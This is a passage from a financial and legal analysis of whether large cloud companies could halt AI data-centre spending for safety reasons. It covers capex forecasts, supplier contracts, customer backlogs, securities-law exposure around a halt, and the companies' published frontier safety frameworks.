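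A forecast can also discourage informed trading by disclosing what traders would otherwise have had to research. Jayaraman and Wu find that managers adjusted their capex only after forecasts that stimulated informed trading. This strengthens the case that managers learn from the market, because if managers and investors had only been reacting to the same news, the adjustments should have followed the other forecasts too. The adjustments were also followed by better performance, although this may be because well-run companies are better at learning from the market.

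On this view, a forecast is more a way to ask investors whether they like the plan than a promise to carry it out. A manager who publishes one for that reason must be willing to change the plan, and investors have weak grounds to complain about a cut that their own reaction helped cause.

This supports the view that guidance is revisable, but it offers little encouragement to anyone hoping for a halt. Managers who follow the share price will spend more when investors respond well to a large forecast. The traders whose knowledge makes the price informative know about customers, costs and competitors, but they are unlikely to know the results of a laboratory's internal safety tests. Managers will therefore learn very little from the price about whether their next model is dangerous. A company that is free to change its forecast may still change it mainly in the direction investors want.

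The price may not be a very good guide to investment either. Lassak (2020) models a manager who discloses private information only when doing so will attract informed traders. Traders do less research when the manager stays silent, and prices become less informative on average.

### Luria's case for stopping and using what exists

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, goes further and argues that hyperscalers could gain from a cut. After September's calls for slower AI development, he told Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would keep building if AI continued to improve exponentially. If progress slowed, he predicted, "they'll just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have." They could then collect the returns on what they had built. Revenue and profit could keep rising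 while capex fell, and cash flow would increase.

If Alphabet had spent only $8.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter, the amount of its depreciation that quarter, its free cash flow would have been about $34 billion instead of minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet could not sustain that cash flow for long. Depreciation lags behind spending that is growing this fast, so $8.4 billion a quarter would not replace all of its new servers as they wore out. But for a year or two, a construction halt would probably leave Alphabet with far more cash, and it would no longer have to sell shares to pay for data centres.

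Luria compared this to Amazon's retreat from warehouse building after the pandemic. By his account, Amazon's cash flow surged because it kept using the warehouses it already had. The comparison is suggestive, but it supports his argument only to the extent that cash flow rose because Amazon spent less on building. Amazon may also have earned more from its customers for unrelated reasons, such as higher prices or lower delivery costs.

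Warehouses also last much longer than chips. A retailer can stop building warehouses for years and still have nearly all of its space. A cloud company that stopped buying servers would have to retire most of its current ones within about six years, and they would fall behind its rivals' servers well before then.

The word "all" matters in Luria's prediction because if every hyperscaler stops, none loses customers to a rival with newer equipment, and L stays small. Luria called slowing down an all-or-nothing game in which either everybody races or everybody agrees to slow. He doubted that a slowdown had begun, because no laboratory had announced a moratorium on training. Dan Ives, another technology analyst, thought that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and he pointed out that China was not slowing.

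### A cut for safety reasons

These arguments all concern cuts that make commercial sense. The chip example shows why a safety halt is harder. When the company decides about its second order, it has signed nothing, so the cancellation cost C is zero. Cancelling saves $10 billion (S), and the revenue it gives up can stand in for L. If demand is weak, L is $5 billion, and the company will cancel even if it sees no danger, as long as R is below $5 billion. If demand is strong, L is $14 billion, and the company will cancel only if B, the value it puts on avoiding the danger, exceeds $4 billion plus R.

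The four companies are much closer to the case of strong demand. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Hood said in October, according to Herrera. Her assurance that Microsoft could slow its purchases depended on demand changing. A halt for safety would mean turning away customers ready to pay, and shareholders might reasonably say that nobody had told them to expect that.

A sudden stop would also be hard to express as a revision. When deliveries are late, the company can move the spending into the next half-year and publish a new figure. A company that has stopped because its latest model alarmed its researchers may not know when it will start again, so it would probably have to withdraw its forecast instead of changing it. Analysts, whose estimates for 2027 already differ widely, would then have to estimate the next year's capex without company guidance.

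Investors would also find the explanation hard to check. They can confirm that deliveries were late when the equipment arrives a few months later. But if a company says it stopped because of an internal safety test, they may suspect that demand is weaker than managers admit and that safety is a more flattering excuse. A company could reduce this suspicion by letting an outside evaluator publish the test results, or by pointing to a backlog of signed customer contracts. Without such evidence, even investors used to the forecast changing every quarter could trust the company less after a safety halt, and R would then be well above zero.

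## The view that contracts bind, and the forecast only reports them

On the third view, contracts with chip suppliers, landlords and power companies commit a company to spending, and guidance mainly reports orders that managers have already placed. If the company stopped building, it would owe these counterparties the same amounts even if it had never published a forecast, or if its investors would forgive any revision to one. The cancellation cost, C, therefore matters most.

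The largest figure supporting this view comes from Alphabet's October call. Fitzgerald quotes Ashkenazi as saying that at the end of September the company had $924 billion of future purchase commitments and $152 billion of "pre-commencement leases and other obligations". The total is $1,076 billion, or 5.4 times the $200 billion midpoint of Alphabet's capex guidance for 2026. But this total combines obligations that fall due at very different times, and some would be much easier to escape than others, so it doesn't show that Alphabet's spending is fixed for the next five years.

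### What the companies have signed

Purchase commitments are the largest part. A company that wants chips in 2029 may have to reserve a supplier's production years ahead. Alphabet (2026) reported in its filing for June that most of its long-term commitments were supply agreements of this kind, and that it expected to fulfil them by about 2030. Its total also includes ordinary purchase orders for earlier delivery.

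Companies also commit to leases that have not begun. A developer agrees to build a data centre and the company agrees to rent it, but the rent starts only when the developer hands over the building. Until then, the company leaves the lease off its balance sheet and discloses the future payments in a note to its accounts. Alphabet's leases begin between 2026 and 2031 and have non-cancellable terms of one to 26 years. Meta's run for up to 30 years, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its March accounts.

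The table shows how quickly both kinds of obligation grew in one quarter. Alphabet's September figures are from *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Meta's June figures are from the news site BTW Media, and its September figures are from *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (金融界, 2026).

| Signed obligations, $ billion | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, purchase commitments | 811.0 | 924.4 |
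| Alphabet, leases not begun | 85.2 | 130.5 |
| Meta, non-cancellable contracts | 349.3 | 454.5 |
| Meta, leases not begun | 279 | 355.7 |

BTW Media reports that in June 2026 Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, up from $92.7 billion a year earlier. Microsoft does not disclose how much of this rent starts in each year or how much is contingent.

In the third quarter, Alphabet's purchase commitments rose by $113 billion and Meta's non-cancellable contracts by $105 billion, net of any payments under existing contracts. Alphabet did not change its capex guidance that quarter, and Meta raised only the bottom of its range, by $5 billion. Guidance for a calendar year therefore poorly reflects what a company has signed, because most of the payments fall in later years and many will never count as capex. Meta's contracts, for example, include cloud computing rented from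 other companies, electricity, and the manufacture of headsets and smart glasses.

Alphabet's energy contracts last from two to 26 years, with the longest running until 2054. Most are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays for a minimum quantity of electricity even if it uses less. They also carry what Alphabet calls "substantive termination fees". Because Alphabet can leave a contract by paying the fee, ending it may cost much less than the contract's full value suggests.

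Construction already under way is harder to value. In June Alphabet had $122.8 billion of assets that were not yet ready for use, mostly servers and data centres, up from $78.6 billion six months earlier. That money has already been spent, so it is not itself a cost of halting. As an invented example, suppose a building has cost $900 million so far, needs another $100 million, and will be worth $1 billion when finished. Finishing it would bring in $900 million after the remaining expense. If Alphabet could sell it unfinished for $600 million, stopping would cost $300 million. Abandoning a site that has a building permit but no construction yet would cost far less.

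Alphabet has also promised to pay some bills for data centres and power equipment if the companies that owe the money fail to pay. These promises, called backstops, came to $98.5 billion in September, according to Rijo, up from $51.4 billion in June. If a tenant defaults on a data centre, Alphabet can take over the lease or find another tenant, and in some circumstances it can pay a fee to end its obligation.

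If every company stopped together, L would stay small, but Alphabet's backstops could raise C. If some AI developers cut back and could no longer pay their rent, Alphabet would owe money on buildings that few other companies wanted.

### The money raised to pay for it

Alphabet raised more outside money in the first nine months of 2026 than it spent on capex. It issued $51.8 billion of notes in the first half of the year. In June it raised another $49.5 billion from new shares, including $10 billion from an affiliate of Berkshire Hathaway. With the notes and shares it sold in the third quarter, the total was about $142 billion, compared with $132 billion of capex.

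Raising this money does not oblige Alphabet to build anything. Alphabet said most of the share proceeds were for general corporate purposes, "including capital expenditures to scale AI infrastructure and global compute", so it can spend them on something else. Its noteholders are entitled to interest and repayment, but they cannot require the company to build data centres. The $20 billion of dollar notes it issued in early 2026 pay an average of 4.80%, or $960 million a year. Alphabet had $242.5 billion of cash and marketable securities in June, so it could easily pay this interest if it halted construction. It can also redeem most of its fixed-rate notes early.

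Meta is in a tighter position because its $825 billion of future contract commitments are about ten times its long-term debt, which was $80.9 billion in September. 金融界 reports that about $121.4 billion of contract payments fall due in 2027, up from $81.7 billion three months earlier. If a halt frightened investors before Meta's planned $95 billion share sale, it would still owe its suppliers the same amount but would have to raise the money on worse terms. Contracts can therefore increase both R and C, because a company with heavy fixed payments depends more on investors' goodwill.

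### Why $1,076 billion overstates the lock-in

In June, Alphabet classed slightly less than a quarter of its purchase commitments ($200.7 billion of $811.0 billion) as short-term, meaning due within a year. If the company stopped building in early 2027, it would still owe money in 2030, but it would have three years to renegotiate those payments, find other uses for the chips or resume building.

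Some of the money is also for things other than building data centres. The purchase commitments cover electricity and rights to show videos, which Alphabet would presumably want even if it stopped building. They also cover inventory. In the second quarter of 2026 Alphabet began recording revenue from selling systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, so some of the components it has agreed to buy will end up in other companies' data centres. These purchases use cash but do not count as capex.

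The total is also less fixed than it looks. Alphabet says its obligations may change with the expected timing of deliveries from suppliers, and it does not publish the terms on which it could cancel or postpone an order. Similarly, BTW Media notes that Meta does not disclose in aggregate how its contracts protect it if a data centre opens late.

The total also understates some commitments. It excludes most of the backstops and any energy contract without a minimum, and where a contract has variable terms, it counts only the minimum Alphabet must buy. These omissions could matter a great deal in a crisis, but they have little bearing on how much capex Alphabet could stop in an ordinary year.

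### How much Alphabet could stop in 2027

A rough estimate is possible for Alphabet because it publishes the short-term share of its commitments. Suppose it stops all construction and all new orders on 1 January 2027. The estimate rests on five assumptions:

- Alphabet had planned to spend $260 billion in 2027, at $65 billion a quarter. This is 30% above the midpoint of its 2026 guidance and close to the pace it needs in the last quarter of 2026 to meet that guidance.
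- The short-term share of its purchase commitments is the same as in June, and the total is the same as in September. About $229 billion would then fall due during 2027.
- Of that sum, 70%, or $160 billion, is for things that count as capex. Alphabet does not publish this split, so the percentage is a guess.
- The $160 billion is concentrated early in the year, with $60 billion due in the first quarter, $45 billion in the second, $33 billion in the third and $22 billion in the fourth. This is also a guess, based on the fact that companies order equipment before they need it.
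- Alphabet can stop all its other capital spending at once and without paying a penalty. This is generous, since builders usually have to make a site safe and may claim compensation.

The last row of the table adds a further possibility, that suppliers release Alphabet from half of the orders due after March.

| Cumulative capex in 2027, $ billion | By end of March | By end of June | By end of December |
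|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | 65 | 130 | 260 |
| Stopped, if Alphabet honours every order | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| Stopped, if suppliers release half of later orders | 5 | 47.5 | 150 |

If Alphabet honours every order, it can stop about 8% of its planned spending in the first three months, 19% in six months and 38% in twelve. With some help from suppliers, the twelve-month figure rises to 58%. The 38% figure depends on a guess about what share of Alphabet's short-term commitments was for capex. If the share was 90%, the figure would fall to 21%, and if it was 50%, the figure would rise to 56%.

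The estimate supports the contract view for the first few months. Alphabet could announce a construction halt in January and still report about $60 billion of capex for the quarter, which an outsider might mistake for a slight delay. But by the end of the year, it could have avoided spending $100 billion without cancelling any orders. Contracts cannot explain why it would still spend that money, so any effect of guidance would have to appear in that part of its spending.

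These obligations are also easy to count twice. If Alphabet pays $160 billion for equipment it has ordered, S, the spending it saves by halting, falls from $260 billion to $100 billion. The same $160 billion should not also appear in C. Alphabet would still receive the equipment, which it could use or sell.

### Backlog as a promise to customers

A company's obligations to its customers may be harder to escape than those to its suppliers. Backlog, which accountants call remaining performance obligations, is revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet earned. Investors usually treat it as good news because it suggests that new data centres will have paying users. But the company has to supply the service before it can earn the money, and for some contracts it has to build the capacity first.

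Alphabet's backlog was $567.7 billion at the end of September, Rijo reports. Microsoft's commercial backlog was $677 billion, up 73% in a year, according to Thoelcke. Amazon's cloud backlog was $244 billion at the end of 2025. If one of these companies stopped building, it could probably serve existing customers for a while, but it might not be able to deliver capacity it had promised for 2028. A training halt would put much less of the backlog at risk, since the company could keep running its data centres for customers.

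A large part of Microsoft's backlog depends on one AI developer. On Microsoft's January 2026 call, Hood said that approximately 45% of the commercial backlog came from OpenAI, which works out to about $281 billion of the $625 billion total at the time. That amount is plausible because, according to the software company VectorShift, OpenAI had agreed the previous autumn to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. If the share was still 45% in September, OpenAI accounted for about $305 billion of the $677 billion backlog.

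OpenAI was a much smaller part of Microsoft's current business. Microsoft's annual filing shows $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, about 7% of its $331 billion total (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June, about three months of Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI. Most of what OpenAI has promised Microsoft is therefore still to come, and depends on OpenAI growing quickly enough to pay for it.

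Other hyperscalers have similar arrangements. OpenAI agreed in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon over seven years. About 3% of Alphabet's backlog, or $16.8 billion, comes from Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns, according to Rijo.

This concentration makes a halt harder if Microsoft starts it and easier if OpenAI does. If Microsoft stopped building, it would risk failing a customer responsible for close to half its backlog, and OpenAI could take its business elsewhere. If OpenAI slowed down, it might ask Microsoft for less capacity, and Microsoft would lose one of its main reasons to build. A few AI developers could also ask for a slowdown at the same time, which thousands of unrelated customers would be very unlikely to do, and those developers are the customers most likely to have safety reasons for asking.

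### Getting out when others want the capacity

Microsoft withdrew from many data-centre projects in early 2025. That February, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that it had cancelled US leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of capacity with at least two private operators. They said Microsoft cited late buildings and late power connections as grounds for ending the leases. It had also let lapse preliminary agreements that would normally have become leases.

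In March the analysts estimated that Microsoft had abandoned about two gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe over six months. They attributed this largely to a decision not to support further training by OpenAI. In April Microsoft confirmed that it was slowing or pausing some early-stage projects, including a $1 billion plan in Licking County, Ohio. It still planned to spend about $80 billion on data centres that fiscal year.

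The episode shows that a hyperscaler can leave some leases when a developer is late, and can drop early plans cheaply. It is weaker evidence about signed contracts whose terms the developer is meeting, because much of the two gigawatts was apparently never under signed contract. The estimates also came from the bank's industry contacts, not from Microsoft's accounts. Microsoft soon went back to signing leases, on a much larger scale. The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026) reported the new agreements in July 2026, about sixteen months after the withdrawals.

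The abandoned sites point to a more general objection to the contract view. According to TD Cowen, Google took over some of the capacity abroad and Meta took over some in the United States. When capacity is scarce, a landlord may be glad to lose a tenant. If a tenant has agreed to pay $100 million a year for a data centre that would now rent for $120 million, the landlord gains $20 million a year by finding a new one, so the original tenant might leave without paying anything. A chipmaker with a long queue could likewise give a cancelled order to the next customer. Under one of Meta's agreements, its commitment to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud services over five years may shrink if the provider resells the capacity.

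In these conditions C could be a small fraction of the sums in the filings, at least for a company that halted alone. If several hyperscalers halted together, far fewer buyers would be left for what they gave up. Alphabet warns investors that problems across the industry could leave it with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy". Some equipment is also harder to pass on than an empty building, because a data centre designed for one company's chips and cooling may not suit another's.

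If a hyperscaler escaped its contracts at little cost by handing over its chips and buildings, its exit would also do less for safety. The companies most willing to take over those assets in 2026 are other AI companies, which could use them to train the kind of model the hyperscaler had stopped working on, so B, the value of the danger it avoided, would be lower.

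## What securities law says about a forecast that is not met

Missing a spending forecast does not breach a contract, so shareholders who lost money because of it would usually have to sue for securities fraud. In the United States, most such suits rely on Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 10b-5. Shareholders have to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about something important to investors, and that they traded in reliance on the statement and lost money as a result.

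A forecast can turn out wrong without meeting the first two requirements. Suppose Alphabet's managers honestly expected in October to spend at least $195 billion in 2026, and the company ends the year at $185 billion. They told investors the truth about what they expected, so the $10 billion gap is not fraud.

Shareholders could also challenge the decision to halt itself, separately from what the company said about it, by arguing under state corporate law that directors harmed the company. But courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and in good faith.

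### The safe harbour for forecasts

Congress gave companies further protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a safe harbour, a rule that shields many forecasts from private lawsuits when they prove wrong. *Duties to Correct and Update* (Mendelsohn and Brush, 2015) links the Act to a wish to encourage companies to publish projections. The Act's definition of a forward-looking statement, in the U.S. Code, includes projections of "capital expenditures", revenue, income and dividends. It also includes management's plans for future operations, so it covers a company's statement that it will build more data centres even if the company gives no figure.

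The safe harbour can protect the company in two main ways. The company can show that it identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the result differ from the forecast. It is also protected if the shareholders fail to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading, and proving recklessness is not enough. If the shareholders are suing the company itself, they must show that an executive officer who knew this made or approved the forecast.

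Managers on an earnings call do not have to read out every risk if they say that a forecast is forward-looking, warn that results might differ materially, and direct listeners to a written document that explains why. Alphabet did this in February by referring investors to its annual and quarterly reports, and Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) opened with a similar notice.

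Courts can disagree about whether a warning is meaningful. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), a trial court dismissed a suit against a healthcare company because the company had published cautionary language. The appeals court reversed because shareholders first needed access to evidence about whether the warnings were meaningful, according to Perkins Coie's *Securities and Corporate Governance Litigation Group Update*. A company that lists a dozen familiar risks but omits the one that most worries its managers may therefore have to defend the omission.

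Because the word "or" joins the two protections, a literal reading could protect managers who knew their forecast was false, as long as they gave good warnings with it. Courts have limited this possibility. In a 2015 case about Harman International, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that a warning is not meaningful if it misleads investors about something that has already happened.

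The safe harbour also does not stop the SEC from bringing a case, because it applies only to private suits. It excludes forecasts inside financial statements prepared under standard accounting rules, and forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. The exclusion for initial offerings does not affect Alphabet's recent share sales or the one Meta plans, because both companies went public long ago. A parallel safe harbour in the U.S. Code, for suits over securities offerings, also expressly covers capital-expenditure forecasts. But an AI laboratory going public would have to defend a spending forecast in its prospectus without safe-harbour protection, which gives it a good reason not to publish one.

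### Whether a company must update an old forecast

Courts agree that a company must correct a statement of past fact, such as the previous year's capex, if it discovers that the statement was wrong when made. They disagree about whether a company also has a duty to update a forecast that was reasonable when made but that later events have undermined. The article *The Duty to Update* credits a 1995 decision of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, with separating the two duties. A decision to halt scaling raises only the duty to update, since it does not change any past fact.

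The 1995 Act's safe harbour does not itself impose a duty to update a forecast, but the Act leaves open whether other law does. Venable's *Duty to Update Previously Disclosed Information* reports that the Seventh Circuit recognises no such duty and that other courts recognise one in some circumstances.

In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine Co* (1995), shareholders sued an engine maker whose optimistic predictions had proved "less than prophetic". Cummins had redesigned its engines to meet new emissions standards, and internal memos described the work as rushed. According to LexPlug's summary of the case, the Seventh Circuit held that a company need not update a forecast that was reasonable when made, but could be liable for one that lacked a reasonable basis or was not made in good faith.

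In 2020 the same court considered the case of a company that had published a preliminary figure during an offer to buy back shares, said the figure could change, and then changed it. The revision did not make the first figure false, as the law firm Simpson Thacher (2020) explains in *Where a Statement in a Tender Offer Was Subject to Change*.

Three decisions from other courts are harder to reconcile:

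- *Time Warner* (Second Circuit, 1993). The company had told investors that it was looking for partners who would help pay down its debt. It was also considering a sale of new shares on terms that would hurt existing shareholders. The court let part of the suit proceed, because a company that announces a goal and a way of reaching it may have to disclose another way that it is seriously considering.
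- *Burlington Coat Factory* (Third Circuit, 1997). An executive had said he was comfortable with analysts' earnings estimates. The court held that an ordinary earnings forecast does not carry a promise to keep investors up to date.
- *Weiner v. Quaker Oats* (Third Circuit, 1997). Quaker had published a guideline for how much debt it would carry, then negotiated to buy the drinks company Snapple, which would push its debt far above the guideline. The court let the claim about debt proceed but rejected one about forecasts of earnings growth.

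Capex guidance resembles both the Burlington forecast and Quaker's guideline. Companies revise it often, as they do earnings forecasts, and investors know this. But managers mostly decide capex, as they do a debt ratio like Quaker's, so an investor could reasonably expect them to say if they had changed their minds. A court that accepted *Weiner* might therefore be more willing to require an update to a capex forecast than to an earnings forecast, particularly if the company had given a definite figure. None of the four companies has yet given one for 2027.

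The notices on earnings calls also help the companies here. Day Pitney, another law firm, notes that a 2010 Second Circuit decision identified circumstances in which cautionary language can remove the need for later updates. When a company has just said that it undertakes no obligation to update its forecast, investors have less reason to treat its silence as confirmation. All four companies have their headquarters in the Ninth Circuit, whose appeals court has not clearly taken either side, so the outcome of a suit there is hard to predict.

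### Known trends and silence

US companies may generally stay silent about important news unless a rule requires them to disclose it. One such rule, Item 303 of the SEC's Regulation S-K, requires annual and quarterly reports to discuss known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect the business materially. A decision to stop building data centres would be important enough to include in the next report.

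*Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) concerned a company that had not discussed a known trend in its reports. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil, and a new international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel threatened demand for that storage. When the company later announced a drop in storage contracts, its shares fell by about 41%, and an investor sued.

The Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation v. Moab Partners, L. P* (2024) distinguished a pure omission, where a company says nothing on a subject, from a half-truth, where it says something but withholds a fact investors need to understand it properly. Private investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) for a pure omission, even when Item 303 required the company to disclose the fact, according to Justia's summary of the ruling, *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P* (2024).

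Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split* notes that the SEC can still enforce Item 303 against the company and that the Court did not decide whether other parts of Rule 10b-5 cover pure omissions. The Court contrasted Rule 10b-5(b) with the law on new securities offerings, under which leaving a required fact out of the offering documents can be enough for liability, so silence is riskier for a company that is selling shares.

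### One halt, three dates

Suppose a company forecasts in February 2027 that it will spend $200 billion on capex that year, and its managers believe it. Its shares trade at $100. On 1 March, after an alarming safety test, the board privately votes to stop training and construction. On 15 March, the chief financial officer tells an investor conference that the company still expects to spend $200 billion. The company announces the halt on 29 March, and its shares fall to $80. The claims an investor could bring depend largely on when they bought their shares.

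| Date of purchase | What investors had been told | Likely claim for the $20 fall |
|---|---|---|
| February | A forecast the managers believed | None |
| 1–14 March | Nothing since the vote | Weak, and dependent on a duty to update |
| 15–28 March | The forecast, repeated after the vote | Strong |
| After the announcement | The halt | None, because the price already reflects it |

Before 1 March, the board might spend weeks considering the test results. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and its size. A 30% chance of a $20 fall in the share price is an expected loss of $6 a share, which many investors would want to know about. But a company does not have a duty to disclose every important fact.

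After the vote, the company can stay silent for a short time at modest risk, at least if it is not selling shares. A construction halt would probably shorten this period. When a board commits a company to an exit or disposal plan with material charges, SEC rules require the company to report it within four business days. Abandoning half-built data centres could well count as such a plan, and the deadline in this example would then be Friday 5 March. A training halt might not trigger the rule, because the company could keep using all its equipment.

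The conference on 15 March creates most of the liability, because the officer repeated a forecast that the board had already abandoned. If the officer knew about the vote, the actual-knowledge test does not protect the statement, and a general warning that results might differ would probably not count as meaningful. The officer also implied that the company currently plans to spend $200 billion, and the safe harbour does not cover claims about the present. Keeping the officer ignorant of the vote would not necessarily help the company, since another executive who knew might have approved the remarks.

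Suppose investors bought 100 million shares between 15 and 28 March and still held them on the 29th. They could claim up to $20 a share, or $2 billion. If the company has ten billion shares, its market value has fallen by $200 billion, so the strong claims cover at most 1% of the loss. Shareholders who bought before the vote bore most of the rest, and they have little recourse under securities law.

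If the company had announced the halt on 2 March, nobody could have bought shares relying on the repeated forecast, and the company would not have faced the $2 billion exposure. Its shares might still have fallen to $80. The officer could also have avoided the problem by cancelling the appearance or declining to comment on guidance while the company prepared its announcement. Staying silent would be harder if the vote came just before an earnings call, because analysts would immediately notice a missing forecast.

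Securities law therefore adds very little to R, the reputational harm from halting, if a company promptly discloses its decision to halt. The law gives companies a reason to announce a halt quickly once they have decided on it, and to avoid repeating confident forecasts while they are still deciding. This could complicate a halt that several companies wanted to negotiate privately, because each would have to be careful about what it told investors in the meantime.

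### Have investors been warned about a safety halt?

The companies' annual reports warn that AI spending may not pay off. Microsoft says in its report for the year to June 2026 that demand is difficult to forecast, excess capacity could force it to write down assets, and trouble raising money could limit its building plans. Alphabet warns in its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 that its investments may not be commercially viable. Amazon's *Annual Report 10-K* (2026) says that disappointing investments in new technology could end up "being written down or written off".

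Microsoft and Alphabet also warn that AI could do harm. Microsoft says its models and training methods "may be flawed" and that poor development practices could cause incidents that harm "individuals, customers, or society". Alphabet says it may be unable to find or fix every AI problem before it arises. But the consequences the companies describe are lawsuits, regulation, lost customers and damage to their brands. In these warnings, neither company tells investors that it might respond to a dangerous finding by stopping development or cutting its capex.

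The companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities in their most advanced models, are more explicit. The table describes the first published version of each framework.

| First published framework | What the company said it would do |
|---|---|
| Google, May 2024 | Hold back deployment or development, or add other protections, if a model neared a dangerous capability before safeguards were ready |
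| Microsoft, February 2025 | Pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate |
| Meta, February 2025 | Stop developing a model that reached its "critical" risk level |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Not deploy a model above its risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards |

In this report's terms, Microsoft and Meta provided for a training halt, Google allowed for one, and Amazon committed only to a release halt. None of the four said it would stop building data centres. Companies can revise these frameworks, but have not treated them as one-off announcements. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) still describes its Frontier Safety Framework as a way to manage risks from its most advanced models.

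An investor who read both the annual reports and the safety frameworks could work out that a safety finding might interrupt AI development, but the companies do not make the connection easy. Microsoft and Alphabet both state in their annual reports that information on their websites is not part of those reports. So when Alphabet's head of investor relations refers listeners to the annual report for the risks behind a forecast, the reference does not automatically include the safety framework.

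A company could fix this with one sentence: "Our safety evaluations may lead us to suspend AI development without notice and to reduce or delay capital expenditures." It could put the sentence in its annual report and mention it on earnings calls. The safe harbour also lets a speaker refer to a document that the company has "generally disseminated" but not filed with the SEC, so a suitably worded safety framework might qualify. Annual reports already cover many unlikely events. Alphabet's mentions earthquakes and vandalism at its data centres.

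The sentence would change what investors understood the forecast to mean. A company that says it expects to spend $200 billion, subject to its safety evaluations, has told them about one circumstance in which it will spend less. If it then halts because of such an evaluation, investors have a weaker case that it broke a promise. In court, the company could also point to its warning about the factor that caused the shortfall.

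The warning would not prevent most of a fall in the share price. Suppose the shares are worth $100 without a halt and $80 with one, and investors learn from the warning that a halt has a 2% chance of happening. The price should drop to about $99.60 after the warning and to $80 after the halt. The company would also still lose customers to rivals and owe its suppliers money, but the warning could reduce R.

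A warning can also mislead investors if it describes as possible something that has already happened. In 2019 Facebook (now Meta) paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had presented misuse of users' data as a hypothetical risk when it knew the misuse had already occurred. A company would have a similar problem if it warned that safety tests "may" lead it to halt when its board had already voted to do so.

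A safety framework could also create liability for continuing to train. If a company promised to pause when it found a risk it could not mitigate, then found one and kept training while assuring investors that it was following its framework, shareholders might sue once the danger became public. They would face difficulties because courts often treat general statements about responsible conduct as too vague to mislead anyone, though a specific promise to pause is easier to test.

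### Investor suits over AI spending

The main lawsuits so far concern Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI. Oracle had raised its capex forecast for fiscal 2026 by $15 billion, to $50 billion, according to The D&O Diary's *Oracle Hit with Massive AI Infrastructure-Related Securities Suit* (2026). Shareholders sued in early February 2026, claiming that executives had falsely reassured investors about when the spending would produce faster revenue growth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Oracle Investor Sues Over Mounting Spending on AI Data Centers* (2026).

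Kessler Topaz, the law firm representing the lead plaintiffs, gives more detail in *Oracle Corporation*. The plaintiffs say Oracle overstated its ability to pay for the build-out from available funds. They point to an $18 billion bond sale in September 2025 and, in December, to negative free cash flow of $10 billion and $248 billion of lease commitments. Later that month, the *Financial Times* reported that Blue Owl Capital, which financed Oracle's largest data-centre projects, had withdrawn from a $10 billion deal.

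The case, *Barrows v. Oracle*, is in the federal court in Delaware, which is bound by the Third Circuit's decisions in *Burlington* and *Weiner*. The plaintiffs filed an amended complaint on 14 July 2026. The last brief on Oracle's motion to dismiss is due on 18 December.

Bondholders brought a separate suit against Oracle in New York state court in January 2026. Scott+Scott's *Securities Class Action Against Oracle, Major US Banks* identifies it as *Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan v. Oracle*. The offering documents for their bonds said that Oracle "may" need to borrow more. Seven weeks later, Oracle sought $38 billion of loans for two data centres, and the bonds lost value, according to Insurance Journal's *Oracle Sued by Bondholders Over Losses Tied to AI Buildout* (2026). The bondholders say the word "may" was false and misleading. A company that had already decided on a halt but told investors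 only that it "may" halt would invite the same complaint.

A November 2026 suit against the chipmaker Intel is a closer parallel to the two weeks of silence in the example, although it is not about AI spending. Shareholders sued after Intel's shares fell by nearly 29% in a day, accusing the company of being slow to disclose the effects of weak computer sales and excess inventory. *Intel sued by shareholders following 29% stock plunge* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Intel had raised $23 billion by selling stock in mid-August, during the alleged delay. A hyperscaler that sold shares between a private vote to halt and the announcement could expect a similar suit.

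Shareholders do not appear to have brought a comparable case over AI spending against Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta or Amazon. The Oracle shareholders say the company spent more than it could comfortably finance and earned too little from it too slowly, so even a win would give managers little reason to fear announcing lower spending.

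## What happened when companies raised, held or cut their forecasts

If investors treat a capex forecast as a promise, a company that cuts its forecast should suffer a visible loss of reputation, R. The hyperscalers have changed their forecasts often enough since 2022 that one could look for this loss in their share prices, although most changes were small and nearly all came with other news.

### Separating a company's news from the market's

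An event study estimates how much of a share-price move came from news about one company. The researcher first uses several months of ordinary days to measure how the share usually moves with the market. On the day of the news, the researcher subtracts the move that this relationship predicts. Economists call the remainder the abnormal return:

abnormal return = company's return − (a + b × market's return)

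where b is how strongly the share responds to the market and a is its average gain on a day when the market is flat.

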